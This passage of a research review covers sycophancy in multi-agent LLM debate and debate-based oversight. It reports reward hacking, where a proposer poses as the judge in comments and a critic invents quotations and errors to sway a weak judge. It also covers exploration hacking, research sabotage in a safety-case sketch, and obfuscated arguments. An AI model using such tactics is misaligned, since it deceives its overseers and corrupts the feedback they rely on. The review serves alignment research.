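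A more basic weakness of a mixed pair is that temperament determines who yields, regardless of who is right. If the peacemaker is right and the troublemaker is wrong, they will tend to settle on the wrong answer. The more accurate agent has more influence only if it is also the firmer one.

Giving the judge the same eight temperaments had little effect, and its accuracy on common-sense questions stayed around 86–87%. One likely reason is that when the debaters disagree, a judge instructed to please them still has to reject one, and the instruction gives no basis for choosing which.

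### Changing the instructions

Simpler instructions have a poor record. Wynn and colleagues promised agents a payoff for correct answers, but agents still abandoned correct answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that told agents to reflect on their answers or verify them. With a version of Qwen3-4B trained only to solve problems alone, one round of debate lowered average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 46.6% to 44.0% with the reflection prompt, and from 44.3% to 43.6% with the verification prompt. Prompting agents to take more care does not give them the ability to distinguish good objections from bad ones.

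In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) adjust the prompts during the debate based on how the agents interact. Their system outperformed single agents and other multi-agent methods on six reasoning tests with three models. They also point out that sycophancy wastes computation, because agents that reinforce one another's responses without examining them need extra rounds to reach consensus.

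In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, the three researchers and several colleagues (Pitre, Srivastava et al., 2026) have since argued that optimising for consensus makes matters worse if the agreement comes from sycophancy or from one dominant agent. They include *CONSENSAGENT* among the methods that optimise for agreement. They propose measuring the discussion itself, for example by how evenly agents influence one another. But in multiple-choice debates, one of their measures counts an agent as responsive when it switches to an answer with more support among its peers, so an agent can earn credit for capitulating to a majority.

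### Telling agents whom to distrust

Sometimes the wrong answer comes from outside the group. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) showed six Qwen and Llama models (3 to 32 billion parameters) a user endorsing a wrong option on an MMLU question and asked whether the user was right. In four more rounds, each model saw the others' one-word verdicts, without reasons, and answered again. The models became less accurate as the discussion went on, so the user's mistake spread.

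The researchers had already tested each model alone on a separate set of questions, counting how often it endorsed a user's answer that differed from the one it gave when asked neutrally. They used these counts to rank the models from least to most sycophantic, and in some discussions they showed each agent its peers' rankings. The final majority's accuracy rose by 10.5 points, and the smallest Llama model's accuracy rose by 22. The same rankings helped on 15 further subjects and worked better than random rankings or rankings based on accuracy.

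Bayes' rule explains why such information should help. If a peer endorses 95% of users who are right and 80% of users who are wrong, its endorsement multiplies the odds that the user is right by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If it endorsed just 20% of users who are wrong, the multiplier would be 4.75. An agent that knows nothing about its peers has to give both endorsements the same weight.

The agents used the rankings unevenly. Without them, the smallest Llama model accounted for 24% of the influence on the next-larger Llama, measured by how often one model switched to the other's previous verdict. With the rankings, its share fell to 15%. But its share of the influence on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen stayed at 27%.

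### Debating only when a model is unsure

Yoa and colleagues reduce the opportunities for capitulation by letting most questions skip the discussion. A leading model answers first, and the system checks the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its final answer. If the model was confident, the answer stands. Otherwise another agent attacks the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a helper offers hints, and after that an agent in the role of a senior expert gives advice. The instructions forbid these other agents to state an answer, so the leader has no rival answer to copy, though it may still accept a bad objection.

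On 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Ordinary debate | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Debate only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The lead over voting is four questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, all four methods scored between 73.0% and 74.2%. The evidence that the method saves computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate than voting.

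The method also can't catch confident mistakes. Across both models, answers in the most confident group were right 85.5% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong and never reached a critic. Answers in the least confident group were right 50.9% of the time. Yoa and colleagues defend leaving the confident errors alone because the critics are copies of the leader and tend to share its blind spots. The same problem limits every repair or vote that relies on copies of one model.

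### Training models on their own disagreements

Liu and colleagues trace the possible benefit of debate to what they call private critique. After reading its peers, an agent forms its own judgement of their arguments as well as counting their answers. In their model, this critique adds a fixed weight *m* each round, divided among the possible answers. Let δ be the weight that the critique gives the right answer on average, minus *mp*, the amount it would give if it only repeated the agent's current belief. If the agent reads *n* answers from peers who are as good as it is, then

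expected new belief = *p* + δ / (*A* + *m* + *n*)

Suppose the Beta(6,4) agent has two peers and receives a critique worth 2. A critique that only repeated the agent's current belief would put 1.2 on the right answer. If the critique puts 1.6 there instead, δ is 0.4 and the expected belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.629. If the agent is more easily persuaded by wrong arguments and only 0.8 goes to the right answer, δ is −0.4 and the expected belief falls to about 0.571. Critique can therefore make debate useful, but whether δ is positive depends on the model.

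Even good critique has diminishing returns, because the agent's total weight grows every round and each new critique moves it less. Agents that read the same text also start to make the same mistakes. By the paper's formula, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent voters. Accuracy should therefore peak early and then decline, as it did on three of the four mathematics tests.

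To make δ positive, Liu and colleagues train a model on its own disagreements:

1. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times.
2. The software picks two solutions, in the more successful version one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
3. It presents one as the model's own answer and the other as a peer's, in random order so that position gives nothing away.
4. The model lists the conflicts, criticises the faulty steps, and either defends its answer or switches.
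5. The model earns +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, for both its first attempts and its answers after the debate.

They compared these models with others that had trained on the same problems without debating. The table shows the average accuracy of five agents on the four tests:

| Model | Training | Vote before debate | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alone | 32.8% | 33.6% |
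| Qwen2.5-3B | With self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Alone | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | With self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Alone | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | With self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Self-debate training improved the first answers and increased the gains from discussion. It uses extra computation, but a 4-billion-parameter model still reached 55.8% after debating when given a shortened version that used fewer resources than ordinary training. The benefit carried over only weakly to other subjects. On a mix of common-sense, medical and preference questions, one round of debate lowered the ordinary 'alone' model's score by 1.2 points and raised the self-debate model's by 0.2.

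The main restriction is that the reward requires problems with known answers. Researchers can't use it to train a model directly on questions that nobody can check, which are the questions Irving and colleagues proposed judged debate for.

### Which repairs increase corrections

Self-debate training increases corrections without making agents less likely to change their answers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average share of agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one fell from 3.3% to 2.2% after training, while the share that switched from wrong to right rose from 5.3% to 9.4%. The trained agents changed their answers more often overall, and a larger proportion of those changes were corrections. Three of the four tests contain only 30 or 40 problems, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but corrections rose on all four.

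Confidence training seems to have a similar effect. When Zhu and colleagues started debates with ordinary and confidence-trained agents from the same first answers, the trained Qwen agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones.

The evidence for sycophancy rankings is harder to interpret. With the rankings, agents changed their verdicts less often, and most models switched to the user's position less often, but only some switched to the right answer more often. Because the user in Kasprova and colleagues' experiments was always wrong, an agent that opposed every user would have scored 100%. Trials in which the user is sometimes right would be needed to tell whether the rankings improve agents' judgement or only make them resist the user more.

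Training does not entirely remove the problem. On the easiest of the four mathematics tests, debate still lowered the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model trained by self-debate by 1.1 points. One problem was to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which equals 2k + 2. Some agents invented a further question about the coefficient of k and answered 2, and more agents adopted that answer as the debate went on. Wrong first solutions averaged about 7,100 tokens, compared with about 2,200 for right ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long wrong solutions dominated what the agents read in the next round.

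## The view that opposed sides and a judge make capitulation costly

Self-debate training needs problems with known answers. Judged debate instead relies on a judge's verdict and rewards each debater for winning. Its supporters expect this to discourage capitulation, because a debater loses reward if it gives up a point it could have won.

### Why conceding costs reward

In one simple version, Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a judge votes several times on whether to accept it. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. Their rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

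Suppose Alice's solution is wrong. Bob wins 60% of the votes on average if he points out the error and 10% if he says the solution looks fine. If he concedes half the time, his average reward is 0.35. Objections earn 0.25 more than this and concessions 0.25 less. Reinforcement learning makes better-rewarded responses more likely, so it shifts Bob towards objecting, even if nobody knows the right answer or notices that he gave in.

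Irving and colleagues do allow a debater to give up. Their debates end when one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Resigning at that point does not worsen the agent's result, because the game is already lost.

In their only experiment, the honest player won more often when the liar couldn't change its answer. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a simple image classifier. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

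*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalizes the incentive argument. One player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its claim, and the other's is one minus that probability. For questions the protocol can settle, the player arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time.

### What the argument assumes

Bob gains by objecting only if he can find the error and the judge can recognise it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairings of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, without training the debaters. A critic improved the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, and not at all in the other two. The critic helped only where it could tell them apart better than the judge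 could after reading the proposer's case alone. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The judge's mistakes must not be systematic either. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but if a judge tends to prefer long arguments, the debaters will learn to write long arguments.

Finally, training has to converge on good play. Irving and colleagues worried that it could cycle instead. Once both debaters became honest, they would have no lies to expose, so they could forget how to expose them and then lose to a debater that started lying again.

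Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what would depend on these assumptions. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe where it will be used. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It makes four main claims:

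1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium, where neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting is one in which a few errors can't cause a disaster.

Claim 1 depends on competent play and convergence. A critic that still concedes winnable points is not at equilibrium, so its capitulation would undermine the case at the start. Claim 2 relies on the judge making no large systematic errors.

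Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying some well-rewarded behaviour so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a critic could never raise a good objection that it wants to keep from people, so the reward for objecting would have no such objection to reinforce. One proposed test is to keep training Bob against a fixed Alice. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back better play. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet, mainly because no method reliably rules out exploration hacking.

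### A critic trained against a weaker judge

The most direct test of the incentive argument is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In the debates, the same model learned to play both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution.

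The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below this but soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, so if six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

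| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. Peak accuracy rose by only two points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate is better at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

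Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. About 30% of the way through training, around 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less related to whether her answers were right.

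With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping training at the right moment. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each training batch taught the model to solve problems.

The researchers also matched each version of Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob to look for the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycling.

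### How training changed the critic

Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when his instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker", to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. He ended up behaving the same way with a different prompt that told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. The incentive argument's main prediction was therefore right in this experiment, and the reward influenced Bob more than the instructions did.

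However, the reward discourages concessions whether or not they are justified. Suppose Alice is right, and a baseless objection would win Bob one of the eight votes while conceding would win him none. His reward is then 0.125 higher if he objects. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also learned to nitpick, for instance by complaining that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such complaints sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority.

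Bob went further against a weaker judge, which the researchers stopped from reasoning before it answered and limited to replies of fewer than fifty words. He made up quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and put his accusations in capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the weaker judge more reliable and her solutions more accurate, although she also used capital letters and accusations. Her reply brought no benefit with the standard judge.

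Bob could also win by writing more, because the judge favoured long critiques. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced. At 150 words he was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless there is a restriction of this kind.

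Allowing draws could make room for honest agreement, but in preliminary runs, debates with draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues do not explain why, but draws may let a critic avoid objecting to a wrong solution. If a draw gave the critic a reward of 0.5 and an objection to a wrong solution won only 40% of the votes, the critic would do better to accept the draw.

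The reward also overcame instructions to mislead. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she started out much less accurate, but training brought her to about the same peak accuracy as before. They also told Bob to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones. At first he capitulated, often accepting obviously faulty mathematics. After training against the weaker judge, he instead invented errors, and the judge believed him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob.

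Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a version of Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems and judge the solutions, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. That may have left the critic with little to gain from learning to find real errors.

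A proposer can keep improving even when the critic deceives the judge, as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose harsh critiques cut the acceptance rate of right solutions from 90% to 30%, and that of wrong ones from 50% to 10%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but they are still 20 percentage points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, so the proposer is still rewarded for being right. Debate could therefore be useful for training a solver even if the judge's verdicts shouldn't be trusted.

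### Whether the critic needs training at all

If capitulation by the critic were a major weakness, training it away should make debate noticeably more accurate. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment, casts some doubt on this. They sampled many responses and selected those that scored best with the judge, instead of training models. Selecting the best of *n* samples approximates training with less compute, since both favour responses that earn more reward.

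For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. The main experiment used 28 questions involving programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles.

On the programming questions, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, as in reward hacking. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most damaging of ten sampled critiques of each solution made essentially no further difference. This selection should eliminate nearly all concessions, because a critique that endorses a solution will rarely be the most damaging of ten. Either the untrained critics seldom conceded, or something other than their concessions limited accuracy.

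Rebuttals by the proposer improved results on programming and puzzles but worsened them on the formal proofs. When the researchers instead gave proposers an equivalent amount of extra reasoning, debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on proofs.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice, because their preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. The two results may be compatible, since choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than full training, which gives Alice time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may help only under stronger pressure, and its sample was too small to detect modest gains.

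The Arcadia critics also answered without reasoning first, to save money. They often listed several supposed flaws, withdrew them one by one, and then found a real one. By then, the judge distrusted everything they said. A critic that reasons privately could drop its bad objections before the judge sees them.

### What an honest concession is worth

A critic that never concedes withholds useful information from the judge. Suppose that 60% of solutions are right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A discerning critic accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. When it accepts a solution, the odds become

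1.5 × 0.9/0.2 = 6.75

so the solution has an 87% chance of being right. When it objects, the chance falls to 16%. After training teaches the same critic to object to everything, the mere fact that it objects tells the judge nothing, and only the content of its objection can help.

The loss is much smaller if the critic capitulates easily. If it accepts 90% of right solutions but also 70% of wrong ones, its acceptance raises the chance that a solution is right only from 60% to 66%. Forbidding concessions therefore makes the most sense when a critic's concessions are weak evidence that a solution is right, and loses the most when the critic has good judgement.

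In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained their critic, Bob, using true answers, and Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. In the constant-sum game, however, Bob had no incentive to report a judgement that favoured Alice.

They also tried rewarding Bob for leading the judge to the true verdict, whichever side that favoured. This would reward honest concessions, but Bob improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge tended to keep its first impression. The method also requires knowing the true answers, so it can't directly replace the constant-sum reward on questions whose answers nobody can check.

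When Bob was prompted to argue against Alice but couldn't find an error, he was supposed to tell the judge which part of the solution most needed checking, rather than call it correct, since he might have missed something. This compromise avoids both a premature concession and an invented flaw. But training will favour nitpicking as long as it wins more votes, and Bob learned to nitpick with this prompt too.

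### Assigned and chosen sides

Another way to guarantee disagreement is to tell each debater which answer to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained copies of Llama-3-8B to argue for opposite answers to questions about short stories, and rewarded each copy according to the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Its accuracy rose by about four percentage points as the debaters trained, but did not rise when the researchers trained consultants, which argue without an opponent.

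Much of the benefit came from hearing both sides, whether or not they answered each other. Arnesen and colleagues also had two consultants argue for opposite answers without reading each other's arguments, so neither could capitulate to the other. Showing the judge both arguments closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Unlike debate, though, this arrangement showed no improvement as the consultants became more persuasive.

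Assigning sides has a serious limitation as a training method. If a coin toss decides which answer a debater defends, the debater is not rewarded for choosing the right one. Half of its training also goes into making falsehoods convincing. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted debaters to choose their own answers, even if both chose the same one, so that "no one is forced to lie."

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would have given by itself, and the other must take the opposite side. In open consultancy, a single model argues for its own answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was right on 88% of questions about a text that the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions where judge and debaters had the same information, and 71% of questions with images.

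When the model had chosen wrongly, judges noticed this much more often in open debate than in open consultancy. When it had chosen correctly, they did somewhat worse, because the opponent sometimes talked them out of the right answer. Such a trade-off can leave total accuracy almost unchanged. If a model is right 84% of the time, and an opponent costs the judge 5 points on right choices but gains 25 on wrong ones, the result is

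0.16 × 25 − 0.84 × 5 = −0.2 points

An opponent can still be worthwhile for training, where rewarding a model's confident mistakes would reinforce them.

The researchers only approximated free choice by reusing debates with assigned sides and picking out the debater whose side matched the model's own answer, so they could not observe what two debaters would do if both were free to choose. Copies of one model will often pick the same answer, right or wrong, and then nobody argues against it. The proposer and critic setup in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment falls between assigned sides and free choice. Alice, the proposer, chooses her answer and gets a higher reward if the judge accepts it, while Bob, the critic, always has a reason to oppose her.

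### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater can also lose to a false argument without capitulating. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the mistake.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and states that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which one. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it again, and he will probably end up challenging a true statement.

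Bob is as confident as before, with good reason. Making him more stubborn would not help, because he can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, sound argument. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they studied. They saw no reliable way for a judge to tell these from honest arguments.

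In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can check. Alice earns reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she gets its direction right.

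Suppose Alice divides the range that must contain the number's smaller factor into four equal parts, and claims that none of them contains it. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false but not which, so he gives each a 75% chance of being true. He can still be sure that they are not all true, and therefore that the number isn't prime. If Alice says that 75% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.25 if that claim is true and loses 0.75 if it is false:

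0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Obfuscation earns her nothing on average, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

This also changes the incentive to concede. A critic who receives 1 − *r* gains by objecting even to sound work. An estimator loses reward if it gives a false claim too high a probability, which is the equivalent of capitulation. It also loses reward if it gives a true claim too low a probability, because an honest Alice can then gain from the error. As an estimator, Bob can express partial doubt instead of having to either endorse or attack Alice.

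The protocol works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right is far less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

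An honest prover with only unstable arguments will lose, even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer. The safety case sketch also relies on the honest prover having a stable argument, and Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to show that real research questions meet this condition.

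The first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition and proves that an estimator can compete with a dishonest prover using a limited amount of extra computation. That amount grows exponentially with the number of parts Alice divides each claim into, so she can use only a few.

The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. With *d* levels of division below the original claim, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, while she can gain or lose up to 1 in a single round. Training would have to detect that small advantage amid much larger random variation.

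## Do models give opposing arguments too much weight?

If a model gives opposing arguments too much weight, other agents can persuade it to abandon correct answers, so a debate protocol should shield it from those arguments or penalize it for conceding. Shielding only makes debate less useful when the model already gives opposing arguments too little weight. Counting changed answers can't show which problem a model has, because many changes are justified. A proper test compares how far the model's confidence moves with how far the evidence should have moved it.

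### Advice of stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, made this comparison, mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They used 2,000 questions that each offered two possible latitudes for a city. The test had two turns:

1. The model chose an option. The researchers worked out its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right.
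2. A new prompt repeated the question and showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also described another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. This adviser had chosen the same option or the opposite one, or another "xx" hid its choice. The model then answered again.

The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could pair any advice with any stated accuracy. A language model has no memory of an exchange that isn't in its prompt, so they could also hide its first answer from it completely, which is impossible with human participants.

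The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy, so Bayes' rule determines how confident the model should be in its first choice after the advice. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. These models overweighted opposing advice much more than supporting advice.

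The ratios are averages over individual questions, so a few questions that warrant only a tiny shift can inflate them. Another result doesn't have this weakness. By Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the accuracy of the adviser who contradicts it. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the confidence below which Gemma 3 12B actually switched more than half the time:

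| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a two-option question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss. When such an adviser disagreed with the model, the model still usually changed its answer unless it was more than 77% sure.

### What the ratio means for a single answer

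Suppose that a model is 75% sure of its answer, which is odds of 3 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are 3 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.29 to 1. Confidence should fall by 18.75 points to 56.25%, and the model should keep its answer. If it falls 2.58 times as far, the result is

0.75 − 2.58 × 0.1875 ≈ 0.27

and the answer flips. Two independent advisers of this quality would justify a fall to 36%, and three a fall to 19%, so the model treats one adviser roughly as if there were two or three. Had the adviser agreed, confidence should have risen to 87.5%, and the ratio of 1.095 would take it to about 88.7%.

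This calculation is only illustrative, because an average ratio doesn't apply to every question and the model's confidence did not move by a fixed multiple of the correct amount. Gemma 3 12B nearly always switched answers when its confidence was below a certain level and rarely switched when it was above.

### When the model can see its first answer

Agents in a peer debate normally see their own previous answers, which makes many models much less likely to switch. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it, averaged over supporting, opposing and missing advice. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When it could see its first answer, it never switched unless the adviser disagreed.

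Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 points, although it had learned nothing new. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. After they subtracted its effect, opposing advice still moved confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. In the example above, the two biases almost cancel:

0.75 − 2.0 × 0.1875 + 0.21 ≈ 0.59

The model keeps its answer, and its confidence ends up close to the 56% that Bayes' rule prescribes. The next table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was, on average, above or below the Bayesian value, in percentage points:

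| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer shown | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −15 | +14 | −31 | −25 |

In the condition most like a debate, where models received opposing advice and could see their first answer, the Gemma models' confidence was about right or slightly too high. GPT-4o was still far too unsure. It switched answers in 83.8% of these cases, compared with 87.9% when its first answer was hidden. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview behaved more like Gemma, switching in 36.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and 81.8% when it was hidden, but the researchers couldn't obtain the probabilities they needed to compare it with Bayes' rule.

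With its answer hidden, GPT-4o lost 15 points of confidence and changed 35.2% of its answers even when the prompt gave no advice. About half of its apparent overreaction to opposing advice may therefore be instability. Gemma 3 12B also changed some answers without advice, but its average confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been, so it provides better evidence that contradiction itself has too large an effect.

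Two further experiments on Gemma 3 12B help explain the choice-supportive bias. In one, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the prompt sometimes showed a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed this answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it was shown. In the other experiment, the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. A debate that removes the names from all replies, including an agent's own, might therefore remove the agent's main protection against switching.

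### Evidence that models underweight advice

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports nearly the opposite result for a wider set of models, using an adapted laboratory experiment on information cascades. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, made medical, legal and investment decisions. In each trial, a model received one clue of its own, such as a patient's symptom, and the decisions of one to three human or AI advisers. The prompt included the reliability of the clue and the advisers, and the model had to reason step by step before it decided and rated its confidence.

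The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave to each source. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a lower weight means that the models used the evidence too little. The last two columns of the table convert the adviser weights into the confidence that one human adviser would produce in a model that started at 50%:

| Scenario | Reliability | Weight of own clue | Weight of human adviser | Confidence after one adviser | Correct confidence |
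|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 65% | 70% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 61% | 67% |
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 58% | 55% |

The models gave AI advisers almost exactly the same weight as human ones. They underweighted all the evidence in the investment and medical scenarios, and overweighted advisers only in the legal scenario, where the evidence was weakest. When the evidence for the two options balanced exactly, the models followed their own clue 61% of the time in the investment scenario, 54% in the medical one and 40% in the legal one.

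*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* attributes the legal result to high uncertainty and compares it to groupthink. That may read too much into the result, because each level of reliability appeared in only one scenario, and something about legal cases could equally be responsible. The absolute error is also small. A model that gives 58% when it should give 55% has overweighted the adviser by half, but a habit of rounding confidence up to 60% could produce the same figure.

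The experiment nonetheless weakens any general claim that models defer too much. Some of these models are more capable than Gemma 3 12B, and in two of the three scenarios they moved less than they should have. But the experiment did not test capitulation directly, because the models had not committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and their own evidence was a clue from the prompt rather than something they knew. The analysis also gave each source a single weight, whether it agreed or disagreed with the clue, so it could not have detected the asymmetry that Kumaran and colleagues found.

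### Instability without any opposition

Another objection is that models change their answers for reasons unrelated to their peers. When Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o reconsider its answers to disputed questions alone, it changed 37% of them.

This figure depends heavily on the question set and the wording. On a set of graduate-level science questions that included undisputed ones, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Agents in peer debates are often prompted to update or reconsider their answers, so the request may cause some of what looks like capitulation.

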